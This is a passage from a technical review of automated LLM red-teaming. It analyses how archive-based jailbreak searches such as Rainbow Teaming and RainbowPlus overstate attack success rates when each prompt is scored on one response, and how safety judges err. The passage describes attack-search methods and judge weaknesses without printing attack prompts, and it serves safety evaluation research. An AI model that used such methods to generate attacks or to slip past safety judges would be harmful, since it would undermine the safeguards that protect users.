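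| Target | Best-of-four rate | Lowest possible average *p* | Highest possible average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

A mixed archive falls between these limits. For example, if half of the prompts always work and the other half work 44% of the time, the best-of-four rate is again 0.95, but the average *p* is 0.72. The limits depend on the four responses being independent and Llama Guard's verdicts being right, and they don't account for sampling error.

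When success is rare, allowing four attempts per prompt can nearly quadruple the success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts for the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and again allowed four responses each, on the grounds that real users can retry. Llama Guard counted 66 of the prompts as successes. With one response per prompt, the success rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.6%.

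The headline success rate is somewhat more likely to have come from stored responses than from new ones. For Llama 2-chat 7B, the rate by Llama Guard's verdict was 95%, the same as the best-of-four rate. If the headline rate had come from one new response per prompt, three more attempts should have raised it, unless nearly every prompt either always worked or never did. Some prompts may never have worked because Llama Guard counted a response as a success only if it violated the prompt's own risk category, so a prompt that reliably produced a different kind of harm would have failed every time.

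The paper's main practical result holds despite this uncertainty. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B on safe responses to 1,200 of their attack prompts, the success rate of 300 others, as judged by Llama Guard, fell from 95% to 0.7%. The 0.7% must come from new responses, because the retrained model had no stored ones. If the 95% came from stored responses, part of the fall is an artefact. But if these archives resembled the re-prompted ones, the true starting rate was at least about 53%, and the improvement is still very large.

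### Averaging responses before storing a score

Earlier red-teaming work has also sampled several responses per prompt. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write attack prompts. They used a GFlowNet, a method that trains the model to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that it doesn't settle on a single best attack. They noted that the reward is random because it depends on the target's response, so for each new prompt they sampled five responses, took a classifier's probability that each was toxic, and averaged the logarithms. They stored this average in a *replay buffer*, a collection of past prompts and scores that training reuses.

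Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging the scores themselves. If four responses score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.79, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.39. For a second round of training, Lee and colleagues kept the prompts that scored above 0.7 by this measure. A single response below about 0.17 was enough to exclude a prompt, since 0.7^5 is 0.17 and the other four can score at most 1. If every response scored close to 0 or 1, a prompt that works 5% of the time would pass about three times in ten million, and one that works 60% of the time would pass only 8% of the time.

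Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, which they revised in 2026, built on this code and replaced the plain buffer with an archive. They train four prompt-writing models and sort attacks into 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. The reward for prompt *x* in the cell for category *c* and style *s* is

*r*(*c*, *s*, *x*) = E_*y*[P(*c* | *x*, *y*) × P(*s* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*)],

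where *y* is a response from the target and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that Llama Guard 3 gives to the verdict "unsafe". The other two factors measure how well the attack fits the cell; the risk category depends partly on the response. With perfect classifiers and an attack that always fits its cell, this reward would be exactly *p*.

In the pseudocode, the program samples one response to each prompt, computes *r*(*x*, *y*) and saves the prompt in the archive with that score. Each cell holds several prompts, and once it is full, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. Training takes about half of its examples from the archive, with a preference for high scores, and reuses the saved scores without querying the target again. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 should earn a reward of about 0.05. If its one sampled response is unsafe, the archive saves it with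 a score of nearly 1, and training repeats the error every time it draws that prompt.

How often this happens depends on how many responses are scored per prompt, which Wang and colleagues do not report. They write that the reward can be estimated from "some responses" and that their settings match those of Lee and colleagues, who used five. If one response is scored, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring near 1. If the score is the mean over five responses, the chance of scoring above one half is about 1 in 860.

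To score a method in the final evaluation, Wang and colleagues sort the prompts it generated into the 154 cells, keep the one with the highest *r*(*x*, *y*) in each, and add up those scores to get a QD-Score. They again don't state how many responses they used. Against Llama 3.1 8B, their method reached a QD-Score of 102, compared with 80 for the method of Lee and colleagues, 46 for Ruby Teaming (a 2024 extension of Rainbow Teaming that adds a memory of earlier successful attacks), and 32 for Rainbow Teaming. Picking the highest score in each cell inflates every method's score, so the order may well be right, but 102 is probably too high as an estimate of the elites' summed success rates.

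They checked whether the result depended on the model that labels attack styles. When a different model relabelled the prompts, the score fell only from 102 to 96. The toxicity scores stayed fixed, so this tested the labels but not the effect of chance on those scores. They also tried prompts selected for one target on five other models. This required new responses, but only from models the search had not used to select the prompts.

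*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that unstable rewards in red-teaming speed up mode collapse, in which a generator ends up writing a few similar prompts. Its training method compares prompts in pairs and masks noisy rewards. The method trains a generator and keeps no grid of elites, so it doesn't directly show how long a lucky prompt can hold a cell.

### One trial per prompt in other archives

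Other successors to Rainbow Teaming change how many prompts a cell holds or how a prompt qualifies for one, but still sample one response per prompt. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses a judge model to estimate the probability that this response is unsafe. It permanently adds every prompt that scores above 0.6 to its cell, without comparing it with the prompts already there. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, the archives held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

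Under this rule, a prompt that works 5% of the time still enters the archive about one time in 20, but it no longer keeps out a better one. Dang and colleagues list robustness to noise among the advantages of keeping many prompts. The archive as a whole has this robustness because the average over thousands of prompts is much steadier than any single score. Individual scores are still noisy, since each prompt has had only one trial, so users have no good way to find the reliable prompts.

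To compare with Rainbow Teaming on equal terms, Dang and colleagues also reduced each cell to one prompt, either the highest-scoring or the median-scoring one. A larger judge model then assessed the results. The highest-scoring prompts did better in all 24 combinations of target and dataset. Against Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 86%, compared with 74% for the median-scoring prompts. How to interpret this gap depends on whether the larger judge assessed new responses or the ones that had earned the scores. If the responses were new, a single score does help to predict success, as it should when prompts differ widely in *p*. Otherwise, the gap mostly reflects agreement between two versions of the same classifier.

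They also tested their method on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, using 400 iterations with ten rewrites in each. A request counted as broken if any prompt derived from it worked. The average success rate of 81.1% over 12 targets is therefore a best-of-several rate, although the attempts were different prompts rather than repeats of the same prompt.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searches over attack strategies instead of wordings. Its grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. For each target, the search evolves a population of 30 candidates for 30 generations and queries the target once per candidate, or about 900 times in total. A rule that looks for refusal phrases scores a response 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for compliance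 (the settings also list a score of 0.8). A new candidate replaces a cell's occupant only if its score is strictly higher. The search filled 36 cells, so each filled cell received about 25 candidates on average.

Mitra reads the finished archives as profiles of each model's weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached scores of 0.8 under different strategies. But each of those scores is the best of perhaps 25 single responses, and one lucky response can make two models look different in a cell. The refusal rule also misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses, mostly by counting ambiguous answers as refusals.

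The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more reliable, because keeping only the best score in each cell exaggerates rare successes but does not hide them. The archive recorded nothing above 0.4, and any higher score would have replaced the one in its cell, so none of the roughly 900 responses can have counted as compliant. Ignoring the judge's errors, the average success rate of the prompts in the search was below about 0.33%, with 95% confidence.

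*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with species, groups of similar prompts that form during the search. Llama 3.1 8B answers each prompt once at a temperature of 0.8. Fitness is the score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the response for illicit content, reduced by 15% if the response looks like a refusal. In one version, the prompt with the highest recorded score leads its species until a new prompt scores higher. In another, the program links prompts through their neighbours and discards none.

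A run evaluates 2,000 prompts, all different because the program removes any it has already tested. Shelar and Desell also pooled 3,139 prompts from five earlier runs to tune the grouping. When a prompt appeared more than once, they kept its highest recorded score. These duplicates were repeated trials that required no extra evaluations, and averaging their scores would have given a better estimate of the prompt's fitness.

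Shelar and Desell's main measure is the average score of the 50 best prompts in a run. The median over ten runs was 0.80 for both versions that link neighbours, and 0.69 and 0.63 for the two with leaders. They do not claim a reliable difference, since their 95% intervals for both comparisons include zero. The intervals reflect variation between runs, so they do not account for the upward bias that every run shares from choosing the 50 highest of 2,000 single scores. Shelar and Desell name repeated response sampling as future work.

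### The systems compared

Of these systems, only Lee and colleagues' clearly bases its stored scores on more than one response. None of the descriptions includes retesting an elite on the original target during the search.

| System | Target responses per new prompt | What the program stores | What a new prompt has to beat | New responses from stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues) | 1 | Prompt, response and Llama Guard score | The elite's stored response, by majority of four judge calls | Four each on finished archives, for the transfer test |
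| GFlowNet training (Lee and colleagues) | 5 | Prompt and average log score | The lowest stored score, once the buffer is full | Only from other targets |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (Wang and colleagues) | 1 in the pseudocode; the settings may imply 5 | Prompt, toxicity score and category probabilities | The lowest stored score in a full cell | Only from other targets |
| RainbowPlus (Dang and colleagues) | 1 | Every prompt above the threshold, with response and score | A fixed score of 0.6 | None during the search |
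| Strategy-level MAP-Elites (Mitra) | 1 | The best-scoring strategy in each cell | The elite's stored score | None described |
| Speciation (Shelar and Desell) | 1 | Prompts, scores and species | The leader's stored score, in the version with leaders | None; named as future work |

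## Why keeping the best single score fills an archive with lucky attacks

A score based on one response can be too high or too low. An attack that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing its only trial, and an attack that works 5% of the time will occasionally pass. Over many prompts these errors cancel out, so the average score is close to the average success rate. But when a program keeps only the prompts that scored well, the errors no longer cancel out, because most of the remaining errors make a prompt look better than it is.

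### How many responses it takes to measure one attack

If a program sends an attack prompt *n* times and the responses are independent, the share of unsafe responses estimates the prompt's success rate, *p*, with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a prompt with *p* = 0.6, the standard error is 0.49 with one response, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many responses.

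The formula doesn't help when every response is safe, because an observed rate of zero gives an error of zero. Statisticians then use the rule of three. A prompt with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* failures and no successes, a tester can rule out success rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty failures rule out rates above 10%, while a single failure rules out only rates above 95%. The second figure comes from the exact calculation, since the approximation doesn't work for such a small *n*.

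Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. With one response to each request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses to each, a judge model, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were, counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

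Comparing two prompts takes more responses than one might guess. To tell a success rate of 0.3 from one of 0.5, a tester needs about 93 responses to each prompt. This figure assumes a two-sided test that would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none, and would detect the real difference 80% of the time. The usual formula is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

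where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. At least 24,000 prompts reach the target in a Rainbow Teaming run, so 93 responses to each would come to more than two million. Larger differences are much cheaper to detect. Telling 0.05 from 0.6 takes about 11 responses per prompt.

### How much of a score comes from the prompt

A search can tolerate inaccurate scores if the prompts differ enough. What matters is how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between prompts and how much comes from chance. The *reliability* of a one-response score is

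*R* = Var(*p*) ÷ [E(*p*) × (1 − E(*p*))].

The numerator is the variance of the success rate between prompts. The denominator is the total variance of the outcome (0 or 1) for one sampled response to a randomly chosen prompt.

Suppose 90% of the candidates a search generates for a cell are weak, with *p* = 0.05, and 10% are strong, with *p* = 0.6. The average success rate is 0.105. The variance of *p* is 0.0272 and the total variance is 0.105 × 0.895 = 0.0940, so *R* is 0.29. The other 71% of the variance in scores is due to luck.

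*R* also determines how well one trial predicts the next. In the example, a candidate's second response has a 36% chance of being unsafe if its first was unsafe, and a 7% chance if its first was safe. *R* is the difference between these chances, 29 percentage points.

One response is enough when prompts either nearly always or nearly never work. If the weak candidates had a success rate of 0.01 and the strong ones 0.99, with the same mix of weak and strong, *R* would be 0.90. If all candidates had the same success rate, *R* would be zero and picking the best score would be picking at random. Averaging *n* responses per candidate raises the reliability from *R* to *nR* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*), which in the original example gives 0.67 for five responses and 0.80 for ten.

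Published data give only a rough idea of *R* for real attacks. When success rates follow the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use, *R* simplifies to 1 ÷ (*α* + *β* + 1), where *α* and *β* set the distribution's shape. They found that common attack methods often have *α* below 1 and *β* below 2, which puts *R* above 0.25. Each of their success rates is for one harmful request, with a new attack written for each attempt, so any difference between two attacks on the same request counts as luck. For fixed prompts drawn from the same mixture, *R* can only be higher. But the candidates for a single cell share a category and often an ancestor, so they may be more alike than attacks in general, which would lower *R*.

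### How often refusals flip

Larsen's tests of plain harmful requests provide the most detailed data on how much responses vary at a fixed temperature. The table shows the share of requests whose label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) changed across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
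| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Five responses per request will often miss rare failures. A request with a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe response will produce five safe ones 77% of the time, so more requests probably have intermediate success rates than the table suggests. However, some label changes are only between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs per request, 24.9% of requests changed label on average across the four models. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

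Larsen also checked how often a single response to a request gets the same label as the majority of five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. But 83% of this model's responses were refusals, so always guessing "refusal" would also have been right for most requests. An attack search has a harder task because it has to separate prompts that work often from prompts that work occasionally.

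Chance can noticeably change even an average over hundreds of prompts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same models five times on a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions at a temperature of 0.7. They judged that the scores varied enough that a researcher could interpret the results differently depending on whether a model had a lucky or unlucky run.

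### Why the first success keeps the cell

Under yes-or-no scoring, a cell goes to the first candidate that draws an unsafe response. In the running example, a candidate has a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance of being weak and succeeding, and a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of being strong and succeeding. Weak prompts therefore account for 0.045 ÷ 0.105, or 43%, of first successes, although each works only 5% of the time.

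On average the cell fills after about ten candidates, and without re-evaluation no later candidate can replace the prompt it holds, because no score is higher than 1. If the search generates 300 more candidates for the cell, about 30 will be strong, and the program will discard every one. Replacing the prompt whenever a new candidate ties its score wouldn't help. The cell would then hold the latest success instead of the first, and the latest success also comes from a weak prompt 43% of the time.

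The elites' average true success rate is 0.43 × 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.36, but every recorded score is 1. An archive of 100 such cells would have a QD-Score of 100, but its true success rates would total only 36. We get the same average from the reliability, *R*, because the expected success rate of a prompt that scored 1 is the average for all candidates plus *R* times the amount by which its score exceeded that average, or 0.105 + 0.29 × 0.895 = 0.36. Statisticians call the overstatement in the recorded scores the *winner's curse*, because the winner of an auction has often won by overestimating the prize's value.

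The problem gets worse as strong attacks become rarer. If only 1% of candidates are strong instead of 10%, weak prompts account for 89% of first successes. An archive built this way is therefore least trustworthy for the best-defended targets, where developers most want to know whether an attack really works.

Monteuuis and colleagues see the same flaw in adding a prompt to an attack collection after one harmful verdict, and they propose adding only prompts that succeed several times in a row. In the running example, requiring two successes would cut the share of weak attacks from 43% to 6% but also reject 64% of the strong candidates.

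### Why a longer search makes it worse

Without re-evaluation, a longer search adds new mistakes to the archive instead of correcting early ones, because each extra candidate is another chance for a weak prompt to succeed by luck. If a target is so well defended that every candidate in all 100 cells has a success rate of 0.01, the chance that a cell has filled after *m* candidates is 1 − 0.99^*m*.

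| Candidates per cell | Expected recorded QD-Score | Expected sum of true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.6 |
| 320 | 96 | 1.0 |

The last row's 320 tries is roughly the number of candidates per cell in a Rainbow Teaming run. At that number, a cell has a 0.96 probability of recording at least one success, so a developer would see a nearly full archive of apparently perfect attacks. The target's failures are real, but each of these prompts works only about once in a hundred tries. The developer could easily mistake this target for one that fails every time in 96 categories.

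### Graded scores: a ratchet instead of a lock

With graded scores, the current elite usually scores below the maximum, so new candidates can keep replacing it. Each replacement has to beat the highest score so far, so the recorded score can only go up. Suppose every candidate for a cell has a mean severity of 0.5, and the severity of individual responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest single score among ten candidates will be about 0.65 on average. Among 100 it will be about 0.75, and among 1,000 about 0.82, even though the elite's mean severity is still 0.5.

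Keeping the best single score does give better prompts some advantage. Once the recorded score has reached 0.75, a new prompt with a mean severity of 0.6 beats it about 7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one with a mean of 0.5. But each new prompt gets only one trial, and the better one would need about 15 on average to win the cell.

Keeping the best single score most benefits prompts whose responses vary in severity. Prompt A always draws a response of severity 0.5, while prompt B draws the maximum severity of 1 one time in five and is otherwise harmless. On its single trial, B has a 20% chance of taking the cell from A, and if it does, it keeps the cell permanently because nothing can score above 1. That result may suit someone who cares about the worst of many attempts, but the algorithm would reach it whatever the user wanted. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for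 Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, warned that an elitist algorithm, one that gives up a solution only for a higher-scoring one, overestimates fitness over time and so favours unstable solutions.

### The same effect in other language-model searches

Attack archives are not the only language-model searches that keep whatever scores best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores higher on a small set of test questions. If the scores of *K* candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best score overstates its candidate's true quality by an average of

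(1 − *R*) × *σ* × *κ_K*,

where *R* is the reliability of the scores and *κ_K* is the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Less reliable scores and larger fields of candidates both increase the overstatement.

In Hu and Tang's main preregistered experiment, small Qwen models proposed four rewrites of their own instructions in each generation. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used in the search. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The luck came mainly from which questions were in the small set. Random responses would add more noise, and Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse when such noise affects each candidate separately.

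They also examined what happens when GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, runs for longer. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, the gain according to GEPA's scores was 38.8 points after 1,000 evaluations, while the real gain was 19.2. After 2,250 evaluations, the real gain was 18.5, and the overstatement had grown from about 20 points to 26.5.

Hu and Tang found less evidence that a lucky incumbent blocks real improvements. In one setting they drew new selection questions in every generation, which removes the incumbent's lucky advantage, and the final gain did not rise. But only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first generation were improvements, so there was often little to block. A lucky incumbent could block more of them in an attack search that keeps producing strong candidates.

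*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) reports a case where the responses themselves were random. McAndrews used evolutionary search to design pipelines of small language models that write code, run it and try to fix the errors. In each generation, each pipeline got one attempt at 25 programming problems. McAndrews then tested the best pipeline on all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. It solved 106 in a single run but averaged 98.2 over five runs. Three hand-built configurations showed similar drops, and McAndrews concludes that single-run evaluation overstated results by 5% to 7% and led the search to select lucky pipelines.

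The 5% to 7% figure is weaker evidence of a winner's curse than it looks, because only one of the four configurations came from the search. The other three were built by hand, so evolution cannot have inflated their results. A single unselected run should fall below the long-run average about as often as above it, so either chance inflated these three results or someone favored good runs when choosing which to record.

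The scores from the search are more informative. In one search, the best pipeline solved 21 of its 25 problems (84%) but averaged 60% on the full benchmark. McAndrews had balanced the 25-problem sets for difficulty, so much of that drop probably came from choosing the pipeline for its high search score. In another search, the best pipeline scored higher on its search problems, solving 22 of 25, but averaged slightly lower on the full benchmark, at 57%.

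### Testing a finished archive with fresh responses

Quality-diversity researchers check a noisy archive by rebuilding it from new evaluations. In a test with a simulated walking robot, Justesen and colleagues re-evaluated every elite 100 times and moved each one to the cell where it really belonged, which left some cells empty. Flageat and Cully use 512 new evaluations per elite and take the median fitness and descriptor. The rebuilt grid is the *corrected archive*. The *QD-Score loss* is the fraction of the recorded QD-Score that disappears:

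(QD-Score − corrected QD-Score) ÷ QD-Score.

If every prompt stays in its own cell, the loss in the running example is (100 − 36) ÷ 100, or 64%. For the well-defended target it is 99%.

The loss measures how much an archive overstates its attacks' scores, regardless of how good the attacks are. An archive of 100 accurately scored prompts that each work 5% of the time would have almost no loss but a corrected QD-Score of 5. Flageat and Cully found that plain MAP-Elites had the worst loss of all the algorithms they compared. In three of their four tasks, it did even worse than a version that only tried random solutions. They attribute this to the way MAP-Elites keeps altering its elites, which leads it to evaluate similar solutions until one gets lucky.

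When an attack's outcomes are yes-or-no, the mean of the new outcomes estimates *p* directly. The median is a poor choice because it would round nearly every success rate to 0 or 1, much as setting the temperature to 0 does.

Correcting an archive of 100 prompts at 512 evaluations each takes 51,200 responses, more than a whole Rainbow Teaming run uses. A user needs many responses per prompt only to find out which elites are strong. Estimating the total, the corrected QD-Score, takes far fewer. One fresh response to each elite gives an unbiased estimate, and in the running example its standard error would be about 4 on a true value of 36. Ten responses to each would reduce the error to 1.3.

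The calculation must exclude the response that won a prompt its cell, because the program kept the prompt on account of that response. In the running example, averaging it with nine new responses would give 0.43, well above the true 0.36. Larsen's data contain a milder case of this bias. Among the 454 pairs of request and model with at least one fully compliant response in 20, Larsen estimated that the median pair would need only two tries. Larsen used the same 20 responses to select the pairs and to estimate their compliance rates, so if a model complied with a request 1% of the time and happened to do so once in the 20, its rate would be recorded as 5%.

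Hu and Tang tested a version of this check that used a tenth of the computation of the search with 16 selection questions. They scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many of the gains such searches produce.

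Scores from fresh responses can be inflated too if someone uses them to select again. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, a 2026 paper on prompt optimization, tested whether an optimizer had overlooked better prompts in its archive. In 12 runs on a multilingual toxicity task, the best archived prompt scored 0.021 higher than the returned one on new test examples. But it had been picked for having the highest of 5 to 17 noisy scores on those same examples. When the best prompt was chosen on half of the examples and scored on the other half, the advantage was −0.001.

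A list of the most dangerous attacks can overstate their success rates in the same way. If a developer retests the 100 elites of the running example ten times each and publishes the top five, those five will average a success rate of about 0.85, although no prompt in the archive has a true rate above 0.6. To measure the five accurately, the developer would need to collect new responses to them.

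## Errors by the judge and randomness in the response

Retesting an attack with fresh responses shows how often the judge counts it as successful, which may differ from how often it works. A score can be wrong because the target gave an unusual response, because the judge gives varying verdicts on the same response, or because the judge consistently misclassifies that kind of response. Sampling more responses averages out the target's randomness, and repeating the judge call averages out the judge's, but neither corrects consistent misclassification.

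### More responses or more judge calls

Suppose a program samples *n* responses to an attack prompt and calls the judge *k* times on each. The variance of the average verdict is

(*σ_R*² + *σ_J*² / *k*) ÷ *n*.

Here *σ_R*², the response variance, measures how much verdicts differ between responses, and *σ_J*², the judge variance, measures how much verdicts differ between judge calls on the same response. The formula assumes that the responses are independent and that the judge's random errors are independent.

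If an attack works half the time and the judge gets about 5% of its verdicts wrong at random, the response variance is about 0.2 and the judge variance is about 0.05. Judging one response once gives a score with a variance of 0.25. Judging that response four times only lowers the variance to 0.2 + 0.05/4 = 0.2125, because *k* divides only the judge variance. Judging four responses once each lowers it to 0.0625. Rainbow Teaming's four judge calls per comparison also don't reduce the response variance.

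Extra judge calls could still be worthwhile if they were much cheaper than responses. If a target call costs *c_T* and a judge call costs *c_J*, each response costs *c_T* + *k c_J* in all, and a budget *B* pays for *n* = *B* ÷ (*c_T* + *k c_J*) responses. Substituting this *n* into the variance gives

(*σ_R*² *c_T* + *σ_J*² *c_J* + *k σ_R*² *c_J* + *σ_J*² *c_T* / *k*) ÷ *B*.

Only the last two terms depend on *k*, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

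*k* = √(*σ_J*² *c_T* ÷ (*σ_R*² *c_J*)).

If a target call takes twice as much compute as a judge call, the example gives √(0.05 × 2 ÷ 0.2) = 0.71, so the best whole number is one judge call per response. The table shows what could be done with the compute of 12 judge calls.

| Judge calls per response | Responses | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.106 |
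| 10 | 1 | 0.205 |

With these variances, a second judge call is worthwhile only if a target call takes more than eight times as much compute as a judge call. In Rainbow Teaming, a judge call probably takes more compute than a target call, since the judge has about ten times as many parameters as the main targets.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (*CyclicJudge*, 2026) proved a similar result for a fixed number of judge calls, ignoring the cost of the responses. They also measured the variances on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge grades from 1 to 10. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the response variance was 0.27 and the unexplained remainder, which includes the judge's randomness, was 1.49. If all of that remainder were judge randomness, the formula would recommend three judge calls per response at the same two-to-one cost ratio. But the remainder also includes disagreements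 between judges about particular answers, which repeated calls to one judge would not remove. Attack outcomes also probably vary more between responses than the grades of ordinary answers do, because the target can refuse in one response and fully comply in another.

Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating among several judges, because some are consistently lenient and others strict. With five judge calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. If an archive used rotation but scored each prompt on only one response, the prompts that happened to be scored by the most lenient judge would tend to win their cells. Each prompt would therefore need enough responses for every judge in the rotation to score one.

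### How often judges disagree with themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical instructions. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, and another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy is given for the summary task and is measured against human labels.

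| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement on summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Self-agreement on conversations | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of a single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of the majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy with sampling turned off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling makes a judge give the same verdict each time it sees the same response, but here it made no judge more accurate. Taking a majority vote of three runs cut Qwen3's error rate only from 20.6% to 19.4%. If its mistakes had been independent between runs, the rate would have fallen to about 11%, so most of them must have recurred from run to run.

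Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The medians were only 4% and 6%, but the rate exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. A majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since both answers in each of the 29 pairs were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so a judge's preference for whichever came first would count as inconsistency.

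When judge variance differs this much between items, giving every item the same number of judge calls wastes some of the calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) develops a method that gives more calls to the responses whose scores vary most. The method doesn't resample the responses themselves, so it can reduce judge variance but not response variance.

A judge can also be perfectly consistent and wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with people separately from its agreement with itself. In safety testing, the evidence on agreement with people conflicts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 to decide whether responses gave usable harmful help. The model's verdicts agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and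 0 is chance). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four specialised safety judges did little better than guessing on a set of responses balanced between harmful and harmless.

Much of this difference probably comes from which responses people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The judges were also older and weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Still, the flagged responses are the relevant ones for an attack archive, because a prompt wins its cell by drawing a response that a judge has flagged. (The paper's counts put the truly harmful share of them at 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts are the other way round.)

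Judges' errors also depend on what they are judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that they disagreed more on some safety criteria than on others. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting or wording could change verdicts, and that no judge it tested was robust throughout.

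### False positives accumulate

Let *a* be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a truly unsafe response, and let *b* be its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a safe one. The judge then flags responses to a prompt with probability

*q* = *a p* + *b* (1 − *p*).

Sampling more responses makes the estimate of *q* more precise, but it doesn't bring *q* closer to the true success rate *p*. For a prompt that never works, *q* equals *b*.

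When one flagged response is enough to count a prompt as successful, even a small false-positive rate can produce many false successes. If *b* is 3% and the errors are independent, a harmless prompt tried 50 times is declared successful at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^50 = 0.78. The probability is the same if the 50 attempts come from 50 different harmless prompts competing for one archive cell. A Rainbow Teaming run has roughly 320 candidates per cell, so a search with this judge would almost certainly fill every cell even if no prompt ever worked.

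Most of the responses that a judge flags as unsafe can actually be safe, even when some attacks work. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 77% of the apparent successes are false positives.

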